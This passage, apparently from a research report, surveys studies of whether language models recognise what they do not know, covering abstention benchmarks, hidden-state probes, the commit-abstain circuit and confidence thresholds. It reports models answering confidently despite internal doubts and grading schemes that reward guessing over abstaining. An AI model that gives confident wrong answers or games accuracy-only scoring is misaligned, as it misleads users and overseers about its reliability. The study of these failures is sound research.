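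Whether such cases violate an axiom depends on what "know" means. Suppose Gemma says that BMW makes the Volvo B58 and claims to know this. If knowledge means stable correct answers, the case belongs in the bottom left cell, as a failure of axiom 5. If the internal ranking counts as knowledge, it belongs in the top left cell, "recognised knowledge", although the customer has received a wrong answer. A tester who wants to enforce the abstention rule should therefore go by the model's answers. The internal measure is more useful to a developer deciding how to repair the model, because an answer the model cannot express may need a different fix from one it never learned.

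People with a word on the tip of their tongue usually feel that they know it. Neither study tested whether models have a counterpart to this feeling, which would be positive introspection without recall.

### Defective questions

Kirichenko and colleagues have the broadest evidence that models often fail to recognise what they do not know. They put more than 35,000 unanswerable questions to 20 models and measured how often each model abstained. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Scores fell to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details.

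The researchers also compared two reasoning models, which are trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. One was a version of DeepSeek R1 based on Llama 3.3 70B, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. Surprisingly, the reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training, where they often invented the missing information. Giving s1.1 more room to reason made its answers to answerable problems more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and worsened it on one dataset.

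The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. In those cases the model had recognised that something was wrong but answered anyway, so the failure was more in how it acted than in what it recognised. A system prompt describing when to abstain also raised the scores of both kinds of model. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such prompts fix the underlying weakness, but the improvement shows that some failures occurred because models did not treat abstention as an acceptable reply.

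The benchmark uses another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether a reply counts as abstention. The judge agreed with human annotators in 88 per cent of cases, so small differences between models mean little. The annotators checked replies only from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. If the judge makes different mistakes on replies from reasoning models, those mistakes could account for some of the 24 per cent. Two pairs of models are also a narrow basis for a general claim, and the newest models in the study date from early 2025.

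Most of these questions are defective, so the results are little evidence of whether a model recognises its own ignorance. The exceptions are the "stale" questions, whose answers depend on events since the model's training. On one dataset of stale questions, more accurate models tended to abstain less often when they should have, but on word problems with missing information, more accurate models abstained more often. Skill at answering may therefore help a model notice missing information in a problem but not gaps in its own knowledge.

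Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and replaced the right answer in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing this option as abstention. They also asked the models for their confidence.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with confidence of at least 80% |
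|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | nearly 100% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69% | 18.6% |

The fifth model, LLaMA-3, abstained on 15.6 per cent of the questions. The paper's other figures for LLaMA-3 are inconsistent because they include more highly confident errors than total errors.

GPT-5 abstained half as often as the older GPT-4o, but made less than half as many highly confident errors. When the right answer was available, GPT-5's average confidence was 81 per cent, close to its accuracy of 83 per cent. Its confidence fell by 12 percentage points when the researchers removed the right answer, while GPT-4o's fell by 5. GPT-5 therefore responded mostly by lowering its stated confidence, and seldom by abstaining.

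The abstention option also describes the situation poorly. The researchers did not remove any clinical details from the questions, and GPT-5 had answered most of them correctly. If a model works out the right answer and cannot find it on the list, the accurate reply is "none of these". Choosing the closest remaining option is still a mistake, but a model that knows the answer can make it, so the low abstention rates do not show that models fail to recognise gaps in their medical knowledge.

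### Concepts that do not exist

Questions about invented things come closer to testing that. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) took apart the names of real things, such as scientific terms, conferences and battles, and recombined the pieces into more than 60,000 new names, like "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only names that did not occur in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion words and word fragments, although a few may still refer to something real.

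A question about what "entermolecule chemistry" means is defective because it wrongly assumes the term exists. The wording doesn't reveal the error, unlike in the question about the dog's prescription, where the dog's weight is visibly missing. The model has to notice that it has never come across the term, which is a judgement about its own knowledge. Jung and Gonen also found that models that abstained often on invented names tended to abstain often on rare real names (a correlation of 0.76). The correlation with common names was much weaker, at 0.32. Invented names may therefore be a usable substitute for obscure facts, for which testers often lack reliable answers.

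Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of replies in which the model does not abstain. For six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the rate was 16.2 per cent when the question was whether a concept existed and 33.4 per cent when it was what the concept meant. If Jung and Gonen asked both questions about every concept, then in at least 17 per cent of cases the models explained a concept but did not affirm that it existed when asked.

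This gap matters for the second stage of the test because a model may say it does not know a term when a tester asks directly, but then explain the term to a customer who assumes it exists. If a shop has no express refunds, its tester should ask "When will my express refund arrive?" as well as "Do you offer express refunds?"

Results varied widely between models. Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain in 73.3 per cent of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in only 7.3 per cent. However, the models that did best on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also abstained more than others on common real ones. Some of their success therefore reflects a general tendency to abstain, which lowers the failure rate for axiom 5 and can raise it for axiom 4. Some abstentions on real concepts may be correct, though, because models often accepted that the concept existed but said it had no particular date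 or place.

Larger and more recent models were not reliably better. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain on 2.8 per cent of questions about a term's existence and 35.0 per cent of questions about a term's meaning. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the failure rates were 2.4 and 41.0 per cent at its medium reasoning setting. At the low setting, the failure rate for meaning was 54.8 per cent, so more reasoning went with better abstention, unlike in the tests of s1.1. This comparison includes only the runs that produced an answer, and at the higher settings GPT-OSS often ran out of space before it finished. Jung and Gonen found higher failure rates in reasoning models than in most others, but they did not compare each reasoning model with the model it came from, so the difference may have other causes.

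Even an abstention can contain invented facts. When Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies, they found false statements about related matters in 11 of them. Those 11 replies follow the abstention rule but break the assertion rule.

They also noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstained correctly because the search found nothing. An agent that can look things up has less need to recognise its ignorance unaided, as long as it treats an empty result as a reason to abstain.

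### Answerable questions that the model cannot answer

The most direct evidence about axiom 5 comes from sound questions with known answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 such questions about law, health, business, software, science and the humanities, each with a short, exact answer from an authoritative source. The models work without tools, under instructions to answer only if they are confident and to prefer abstaining to giving a wrong answer.

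A grading model classifies each reply as right, partly right, wrong or abstained. For a question about the energy content of a fuel, for instance, the right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly right. The benchmark has two main measures besides accuracy:

Net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model answered correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest.

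| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 36 | 4 | 36 ÷ 40 = 90% | 60 − 36 = 24 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 50 − 10 = 40 |

Model A gives more right answers, so a test that scored only accuracy would rank it higher and reward guessing. Model B has a much lower hallucination rate and a higher net score. A customer who cannot check the answers is better off with B, because 10 of its 60 answers are wrong, compared with 36 of A's 96.

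When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was among the most accurate, with 39 per cent, but had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 per cent of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26 per cent, so it recognised its ignorance far more often than GPT-5 did.

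A revised version followed in October 2026. At the start of November, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the leaders were:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. The new version omits questions that had become too easy to separate the models, and most models score lower on it than on the old one. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, but if anything the rise from 4.8 to 54 understates the improvement. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the rise, because models score almost the same on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published as on those it keeps private.

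The formulas imply that Gemini 4 Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11 per cent and a net score of 54, got about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, with 68 right and a net score of 46, must have got about 22 wrong, which is more than two thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly. So the most accurate model on the list guessed at most of what it did not know, while a less accurate one usually abstained. The best models of late 2026 can recognise much of their ignorance about facts of this kind when instructed to abstain, but even a hallucination rate of 4 per cent falls short of the perfect record that axiom 5 requires.

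Neither measure shows how often axiom 4 fails, because the benchmark runs only the second stage of the test and counts every abstention as a question the model could not answer. Suppose the model from the two-by-two table answers whenever it says it knows, and all 18 of its unfounded answers are wrong. It gets 54 questions right, gets 18 wrong and abstains on 28, so its hallucination rate is 18 ÷ 46, or 39 per cent, although axiom 5 fails for 45 per cent of what it does not know. If it withheld 30 known answers instead of 6, its hallucination rate would fall to 18 ÷ 70, or 26 per cent, without any improvement in recognising its ignorance.

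The net score penalises unnecessary abstentions, which would lower it from 36 to 12 in this example. But a model that abstained on every question would score 0, enough to rank fourth at the original launch. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42 per cent of the questions. To find out how many abstentions were unnecessary, a tester can ask the model the same questions again and require an answer. Those it consistently answers correctly belong in the top right cell of the table.

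## Looking for a marker of ignorance inside the model

An agent talking to a customer has no list of correct answers to check itself against, as a tester does. It can abstain when it lacks an answer only if its internal state differs from its state when it has one. In practice, different questions always produce different activations, so researchers look for a marker of ignorance, a feature that appears across many questions the model cannot answer, does not appear when it can, and still works on new questions.

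They look for it in the model's hidden states. A model splits its input into words and word fragments and processes them layer by layer. After each layer it has a list of numbers for every fragment, usually several thousand of them, and this list is the fragment's hidden state at that layer. A linear probe turns a hidden state into a single score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the hidden state. The researcher chooses the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b so that the score separates examples labelled correct from those labelled wrong, then tests the probe on new examples. The classifier that ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" was a probe of this kind. The score does not affect the model's reply unless a developer connects the two.

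AUROC, which was used for P(IK), also measures how well a probe separates correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one, three give the correct answer the higher score, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

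### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that mark whether a model recognises a name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a possible feature and is active when it contributes to the sum.

The researchers asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, regardless of the type of name. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, while the misspelt "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature. The clearest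 features were in the middle layers.

These features also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller model's chat version, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, it declined far less often. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. When the researchers strengthened the known-name feature, the model made up an answer. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

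Part of the explanation is attention, the mechanism that passes information from one position in the text to another. The unknown-name feature weakened attention to the name in later parts of the model when they retrieve facts about it.

A model can have such a marker without its answers showing it. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the features shifted this answer only a little. A tester who relies on asking "Do you know this?" could therefore record a failure of axiom 5 even though the model's hidden states mark the name as unknown. Whether models can report their internal states at all is a separate question.

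A model may recognise a person's name and know a great deal about them without knowing the answer to a particular question, such as their date of birth. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers directly. The best one in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. It was active on text about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation".

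### Errors that resemble recall

A model can also know a lot about the subject of a question and give a wrong answer because of what it knows. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate this with Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu. His name occurs so often near "Chicago" that a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". If the sentence is about the obscure Brenda Johnston, the model may write "Portland", although nothing it has learned connects her with that city. "Chicago" is an associated error, produced by a strong association with the subject, and "Portland" is an unassociated error.

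The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences to complete about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they ran the sentences again while blocking attention to the person's name, so that information about the person could not reach the point where the model chose its next word. They then measured how far this changed the probabilities of the possible next words. If P is the distribution before the block, Q the distribution after it, and M the average of the two, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

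JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/M(x)).

It is zero if the block changes nothing. Cheang and colleagues classified an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because many correct answers must also fall below that average. It also guarantees that associated errors depend on the name about as much as correct answers do. The researchers acknowledge this and report that the resemblance persisted when they disturbed other parts of the computation instead.

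LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The researchers tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The figures are AUROC values for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the sentence | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
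| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Measuring agreement among five sampled answers to each question did not help much either, because a model that answers "Chicago" once tends to give that answer every time. The AUROC was 0.62 for LLaMA's associated errors and 0.84 for its unassociated ones.

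Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true. This resembles Stalnaker's account of belief, in which an agent can know that it does not know if it believes neither answer, but not if it has a false belief. When LLaMA made unassociated errors, it spread its probability over many possible answers, much like an agent without a belief. When it made associated errors, it concentrated its probability on a few answers, as it did when it was right.

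#### Training the model to decline

If the two kinds of error leave different traces, it should be easier to train a model to avoid one than the other. Cheang and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, and another to decline 1,000 on which it had made associated errors. Both copies were also trained to keep 1,000 correct answers. On new questions, the first copy declined 82 per cent of those that had led to unassociated errors, while the second declined only 33 per cent of those that had led to associated errors.

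The copy that reached 82 per cent also declined 28 per cent of the questions with associated errors and 29.5 per cent of those the original model had answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to decline a question when the original model's answer was an associated error, such as "Chicago", than when that answer was correct.

#### What the overlap costs

Suppose a developer could detect every unassociated error but could not tell associated errors from correct answers at all. With LLaMA's counts, the agent would abstain on 7,381 questions and answer the other 4,912. Its accuracy on those would be

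3,506 ÷ (3,506 + 1,406) ≈ 71 per cent.

This is much better than the 29 per cent it would get by answering everything, but more than a quarter of its answers would still be wrong. Withholding some of the 4,912 at random would not improve accuracy, because it would remove correct and wrong answers in the same proportion.

In practice, the probe on the final hidden state separates correct answers from associated errors slightly better than chance. With its threshold set at 0.5, it flagged 60 per cent of associated errors and let through 68 per cent of correct answers. Applied to the same counts, it would leave about 2,380 correct answers and 560 errors, an accuracy of 81 per cent. The agent would gain ten percentage points of accuracy but withhold nearly a third of its correct answers.

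The problem is worse for well-known subjects. Among the least popular people in the data, 1 per cent of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 94 per cent were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 14 and 34 per cent. Associated errors made up 29 per cent of all errors about popular people, compared with 16 per cent in the data as a whole. If customers mostly ask about familiar things, a test on obscure facts will understate how often an agent makes the errors that are hardest to detect.

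Both models are small, and the questions cover only four kinds of fact about people. Cheang and colleagues did not ask the models to state their confidence or study reasoning models. Other research suggests that a model's hidden states can reveal some confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined questions about financial documents for which a model gave the same answer in all eight samples. On one set of questions, a probe that read the hidden states before the model began its answer separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73, better than signals taken from the output. On another set, which contained few wrong answers, the study did not establish this advantage. An error repeated in all eight samples is not necessarily associated in Cheang and colleagues' sense, and a mistake in reading a document may differ from a false memory.

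Hidden states may also add little to what a developer can learn from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the available output signals into a strong detector. Adding hidden states to it raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Most studies report how well a probe works alone, which can make it look more useful than it would be when combined with a good detector of another kind.

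### Why a model answers although it has a signal to abstain

A model may also fail to abstain because it has a usable signal that does not determine its reply. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. Half the task was to recognise unanswerable questions. Some of these had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. The refund question after "accepted" is of the second type.

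Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first word or fragment a score. The researchers listed the fragments that typically begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", and treated all others as the beginning of an answer. They then defined a margin for each question x:

Δ(x) = highest score for beginning an answer − highest score for beginning an abstention.

A positive margin means the model prefers to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.91, depending on the model and the dataset. The models still preferred to answer 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

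The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could look for the components that raise or lower it. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them all in another. Components whose gates stayed shut despite the pressure to open them favour abstention, and those whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close them favour answering. Nguyen and colleagues call these components the commit-abstain circuit, which contained about 5 per cent of all components in the median model.

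The components that favour answering tend to come earlier than those that favour abstention. On unanswerable questions, the contributions pushed towards an answer through about the first 80 per cent of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. The components that favour abstention then corrected this, but often not by enough. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B was left with a margin of +3.25 in favour of answering and answered a question that has no answer.

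Strengthening the correction makes the model more cautious about answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. When the researchers moderately amplified the abstention components, the share of unanswerable questions the models would answer fell from about 30 to 20 per cent, but the share of answerable questions on which they would abstain rose from 32 to 42 per cent. Removing the components that favour answering made the margin a much poorer guide to whether a question was answerable, because those components also carry information about answerability.

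Reading the circuit and making the decision outside the model worked better. A small network trained on the components' separate contributions decided correctly in 81 per cent of cases, 12 percentage points more than the model's own margin, and cut unnecessary abstentions from 32 to 13 per cent. On two datasets it was not trained on, its gain over the margin averaged 7 points. Adding up the contributions to form the margin evidently discards information that a separate rule can use.

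Models may differ in their default reply. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about this research, Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits that reluctance. In such a model, an error would come from wrongly inhibiting the reluctance rather than from a late correction.

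The results from Nguyen and colleagues explain failures to act on a defect that the model could detect in the question or the text. They did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results offer no remedy when a model answers "Chicago" to a question about Obama's birthplace. That question is answerable, and the model has a strong association to draw on.

### Whether an outside model would do as well

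Like P(IK), a probe may mostly measure how hard a question is. Philosophers say people have privileged access when they can know their own states of mind in a way that others cannot. The counterpart for a model would be information about its own states that nobody could recover from the input alone.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own hidden states predict the correctness of its answers better than other models' hidden states do. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether its answer to a question would be correct. One probe used the model's own hidden states as it read the question, and the others used the hidden states of different models reading the same question. On the full question sets, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage for either factual questions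 or mathematics.

The researchers suspected that they had missed a difference because the models agreed so often. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions, so evidence that an outside model would answer correctly was also good evidence that the target model would. They therefore repeated the comparison, without retraining the probes, on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

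The model's own states then did better in all nine comparisons on factual questions, but only slightly. When the researchers added a model with 32 billion weights, the gain in AUROC on two of the three factual datasets ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. The advantage emerged in the early to middle layers and tended to grow in later ones, which would fit a signal that comes from retrieving facts. In mathematics, the model's own states gave no advantage, perhaps because a problem's difficulty depends mostly on its structure.

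Restricting the test to disagreements puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any sign that it succeeded is now a sign that the target model failed. The result is better evidence that a private signal exists than of how useful the signal is in practice, where nobody knows beforehand which questions the models will disagree on.

Much of the signal that probes use is not private. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the model's hidden states as it read only those words. On the factual datasets, the new probes retained between 54 and 75 per cent of the original probes' advantage over chance. Familiarity with the things mentioned in a question seems to explain a large part of what probes detect. This fits the known-name features, and it also fits the difficulty with associated errors, since Obama is familiar to the model whether it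 answers Honolulu or Chicago.

### What a probe can replace in the requirement

For facts learned in training, a probe can provide the knowledge test that the abstention rule requires. The software computes the probe's score before the model replies, and if the score is too low, it has the agent abstain or look the answer up. The agent's local state determines the score if that state includes the weights as well as the context, so the test does not depend on a random draw. It also does not depend on whether the model treats abstention as an acceptable reply, which was part of the problem in the models Nguyen and colleagues studied.

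As with other forms of algorithmic knowledge, the result may be wrong, so the developer has to measure how often a high score accompanies a wrong answer and how often a low score accompanies a correct one. The developer should report associated and unassociated errors separately, as Cheang and colleagues recommend, because good performance on one can hide poor performance on the other. The test questions should also resemble customers' questions. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared several families of detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and found that none was best on every benchmark.

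No probe can reveal whether the refund has gone through, because the hidden states after "accepted" are the same in w₁ and w₂. At best, a probe can detect that the conversation does not settle the question, and a simple check for a final status would do this more reliably.

Probes may be more useful for an agent's choice of action. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) used hidden states to detect incorrect tool calls, and caught 86 per cent of those made by GPT-OSS 20B. This method caught more incorrect calls than methods that compare several sampled calls, but it was less accurate overall because it raised more false alarms. Its advantage is that it works while the model writes the call, without repeated sampling.

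A company that uses a commercial model usually cannot read its hidden states. It could instead give the same questions to an open model and train a probe on that model's hidden states to predict whether the commercial model will answer correctly. Ashuach and colleagues found that, on ordinary sets of questions, another model's hidden states predict correctness about as well as the answering model's own. The company would need a record of which answers the commercial model got right, and would have to update it whenever the supplier changed the model.

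For associated errors, *When the Wrong Key Wins* and Cheang and colleagues both suggest using evidence from outside the model. The abstention rule permits a lookup, but if only a low score triggers it, an agent about to say "Chicago" may never look up the answer. For facts where a mistake would be serious, the developer should therefore require a lookup whatever the probe's score.

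## Setting a confidence threshold and checking that it is followed

Under the probabilistic reading of "know", "answer only if you know" becomes "answer only if the probability that your answer is correct exceeds t". A probe, P(True) and a model's stated confidence each give the developer a number to compare with t, but the developer still has to choose t, get the agent to apply it, and check that it does.

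### Deriving the threshold from the cost of an error

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)L.

This is better than abstaining exactly when p > L/(1 + L). If we call that value t and solve for L, we get the penalty that goes with each threshold:

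L = t/(1 − t).

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

A rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention creates the same incentive, because answering scores p on average and abstaining scores t.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose telling the model the rule along with the question. Their preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A developer who copied the 2 would set a threshold of two thirds.

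The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false weight limit for a lift. In the earlier example, 98 per cent of accepted refunds had gone through, so answering "yes" is worthwhile as long as L is below 0.98/0.02 = 49. The shop therefore has to judge whether a false "yes" does more than 49 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

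Now suppose t is 0.75, and out of 100 questions an agent gets 56 right, gets 24 wrong and abstains on 20. Its score per question is

(56 − 3 × 24)/100 = −0.16.

An agent that abstained on everything would score 0. The score is negative because the 80 answers were right only 70 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold:

score = coverage × (accuracy − t)/(1 − t) = 0.8 × (0.70 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.16.

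With a threshold of 0.5, the same replies would score (56 − 24)/100 = 0.32.

An agent can get a positive score without following the threshold. Suppose it gives 60 answers with a 90 per cent chance of being correct and 20 with a 60 per cent chance. It can expect 66 right answers and 14 wrong ones, for a score of 0.24 at t = 0.75. If it withheld the 20 answers below the threshold, it could expect to score 0.36.

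### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 0, so the threshold is also 0, and guessing is better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority grade this way. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so they continue to favour guessing.

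The paper also explains why models have so many false answers to offer. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Imagine a set of plausible responses, of which those in V are valid and those in E are errors, and suppose the training text contains no errors at all. We can turn any model into a classifier by calling a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. We test this classifier on a mixture in which half the examples are valid responses from the source of the training text and half are errors picked at random. The theorem is then:

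model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model and the training text produce responses above the cut-off. The factor of 2 is easiest to see for errors that the classifier accepts. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

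The theorem gives a meaningful lower bound on the error rate when no pattern separates valid responses from errors. Birthdays are an example, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. A second theorem implies that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so this second bound does not affect them.

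Neither theorem prevents a model from abstaining. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large. Later training can therefore reduce errors by making the model less calibrated in this sense, but Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading discourages developers from doing so.

A test of a simple remedy on four leading models of 2025 illustrates the incentive. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree.

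| Model | Accuracy, without and with the remedy | Score at penalty 1, rule not stated | Score at penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The first number in each cell is the result without the remedy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy for all four models, but a penalty of 1 makes it worthwhile for all four, whether or not the prompt mentions the penalty. Stating the rule also raised the scores of the untreated models. The experiment shows what a developer gains by choosing one measure over another, but not how much of the models' guessing came from past grading.

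### Stating the threshold in the prompt

The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below 0 without the remedy, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Moon examined what a rise in abstention proves. To follow a stated threshold t, a model must have a usable estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, compare that estimate with t, and treat abstention as an available reply. An instruction that mentions abstention could make the model abstain more by affecting only the last of these.

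The study used 12 versions of small open models: three stages of training for each of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Moon asked them 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The prompt stated the threshold and how many points an abstention would earn. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

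| | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more often when the penalty for errors was nine times as large.

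A model's estimate is not observable, but if the estimate stays the same whatever the threshold, a question that the model declines at one threshold must also be declined at every higher one. Without the extra line, the models broke this condition on 13.5 per cent of questions on average, and one of them did so on 40 per cent. (The stated threshold could itself have changed their estimates, which the study cannot exclude.)

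With the line, such reversals were rare. The models may have treated nearly every answer as less than 50 per cent likely to be correct, in which case abstaining at every threshold would follow the rule. The final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon required it to answer those 483, it was right 32 per cent of the time. Abstaining on most of them was therefore sensible, but the model also withheld about 155 correct answers, which a tester could not have learned from the abstention rate alone.

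#### When the prompt supplies the probability

Moon gave the models a probability estimate to find out whether they had lacked one or failed to use it. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, for instance 80 per cent, and asked whether to give the answer. A model that follows the rule gives this answer if the threshold is 0.5 and withholds it if the threshold is 0.9. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt posed the same choice in the abstract, without a question or an answer.

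Success at this task did not carry over to real questions. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but with the "I abstain" line its abstention rate rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9.

The wording of the prompt affected the abstention rate more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35 and 10 per cent. The rate was 9 per cent with a request for brevity, and 55 per cent with a line that permitted abstention but mentioned no threshold.

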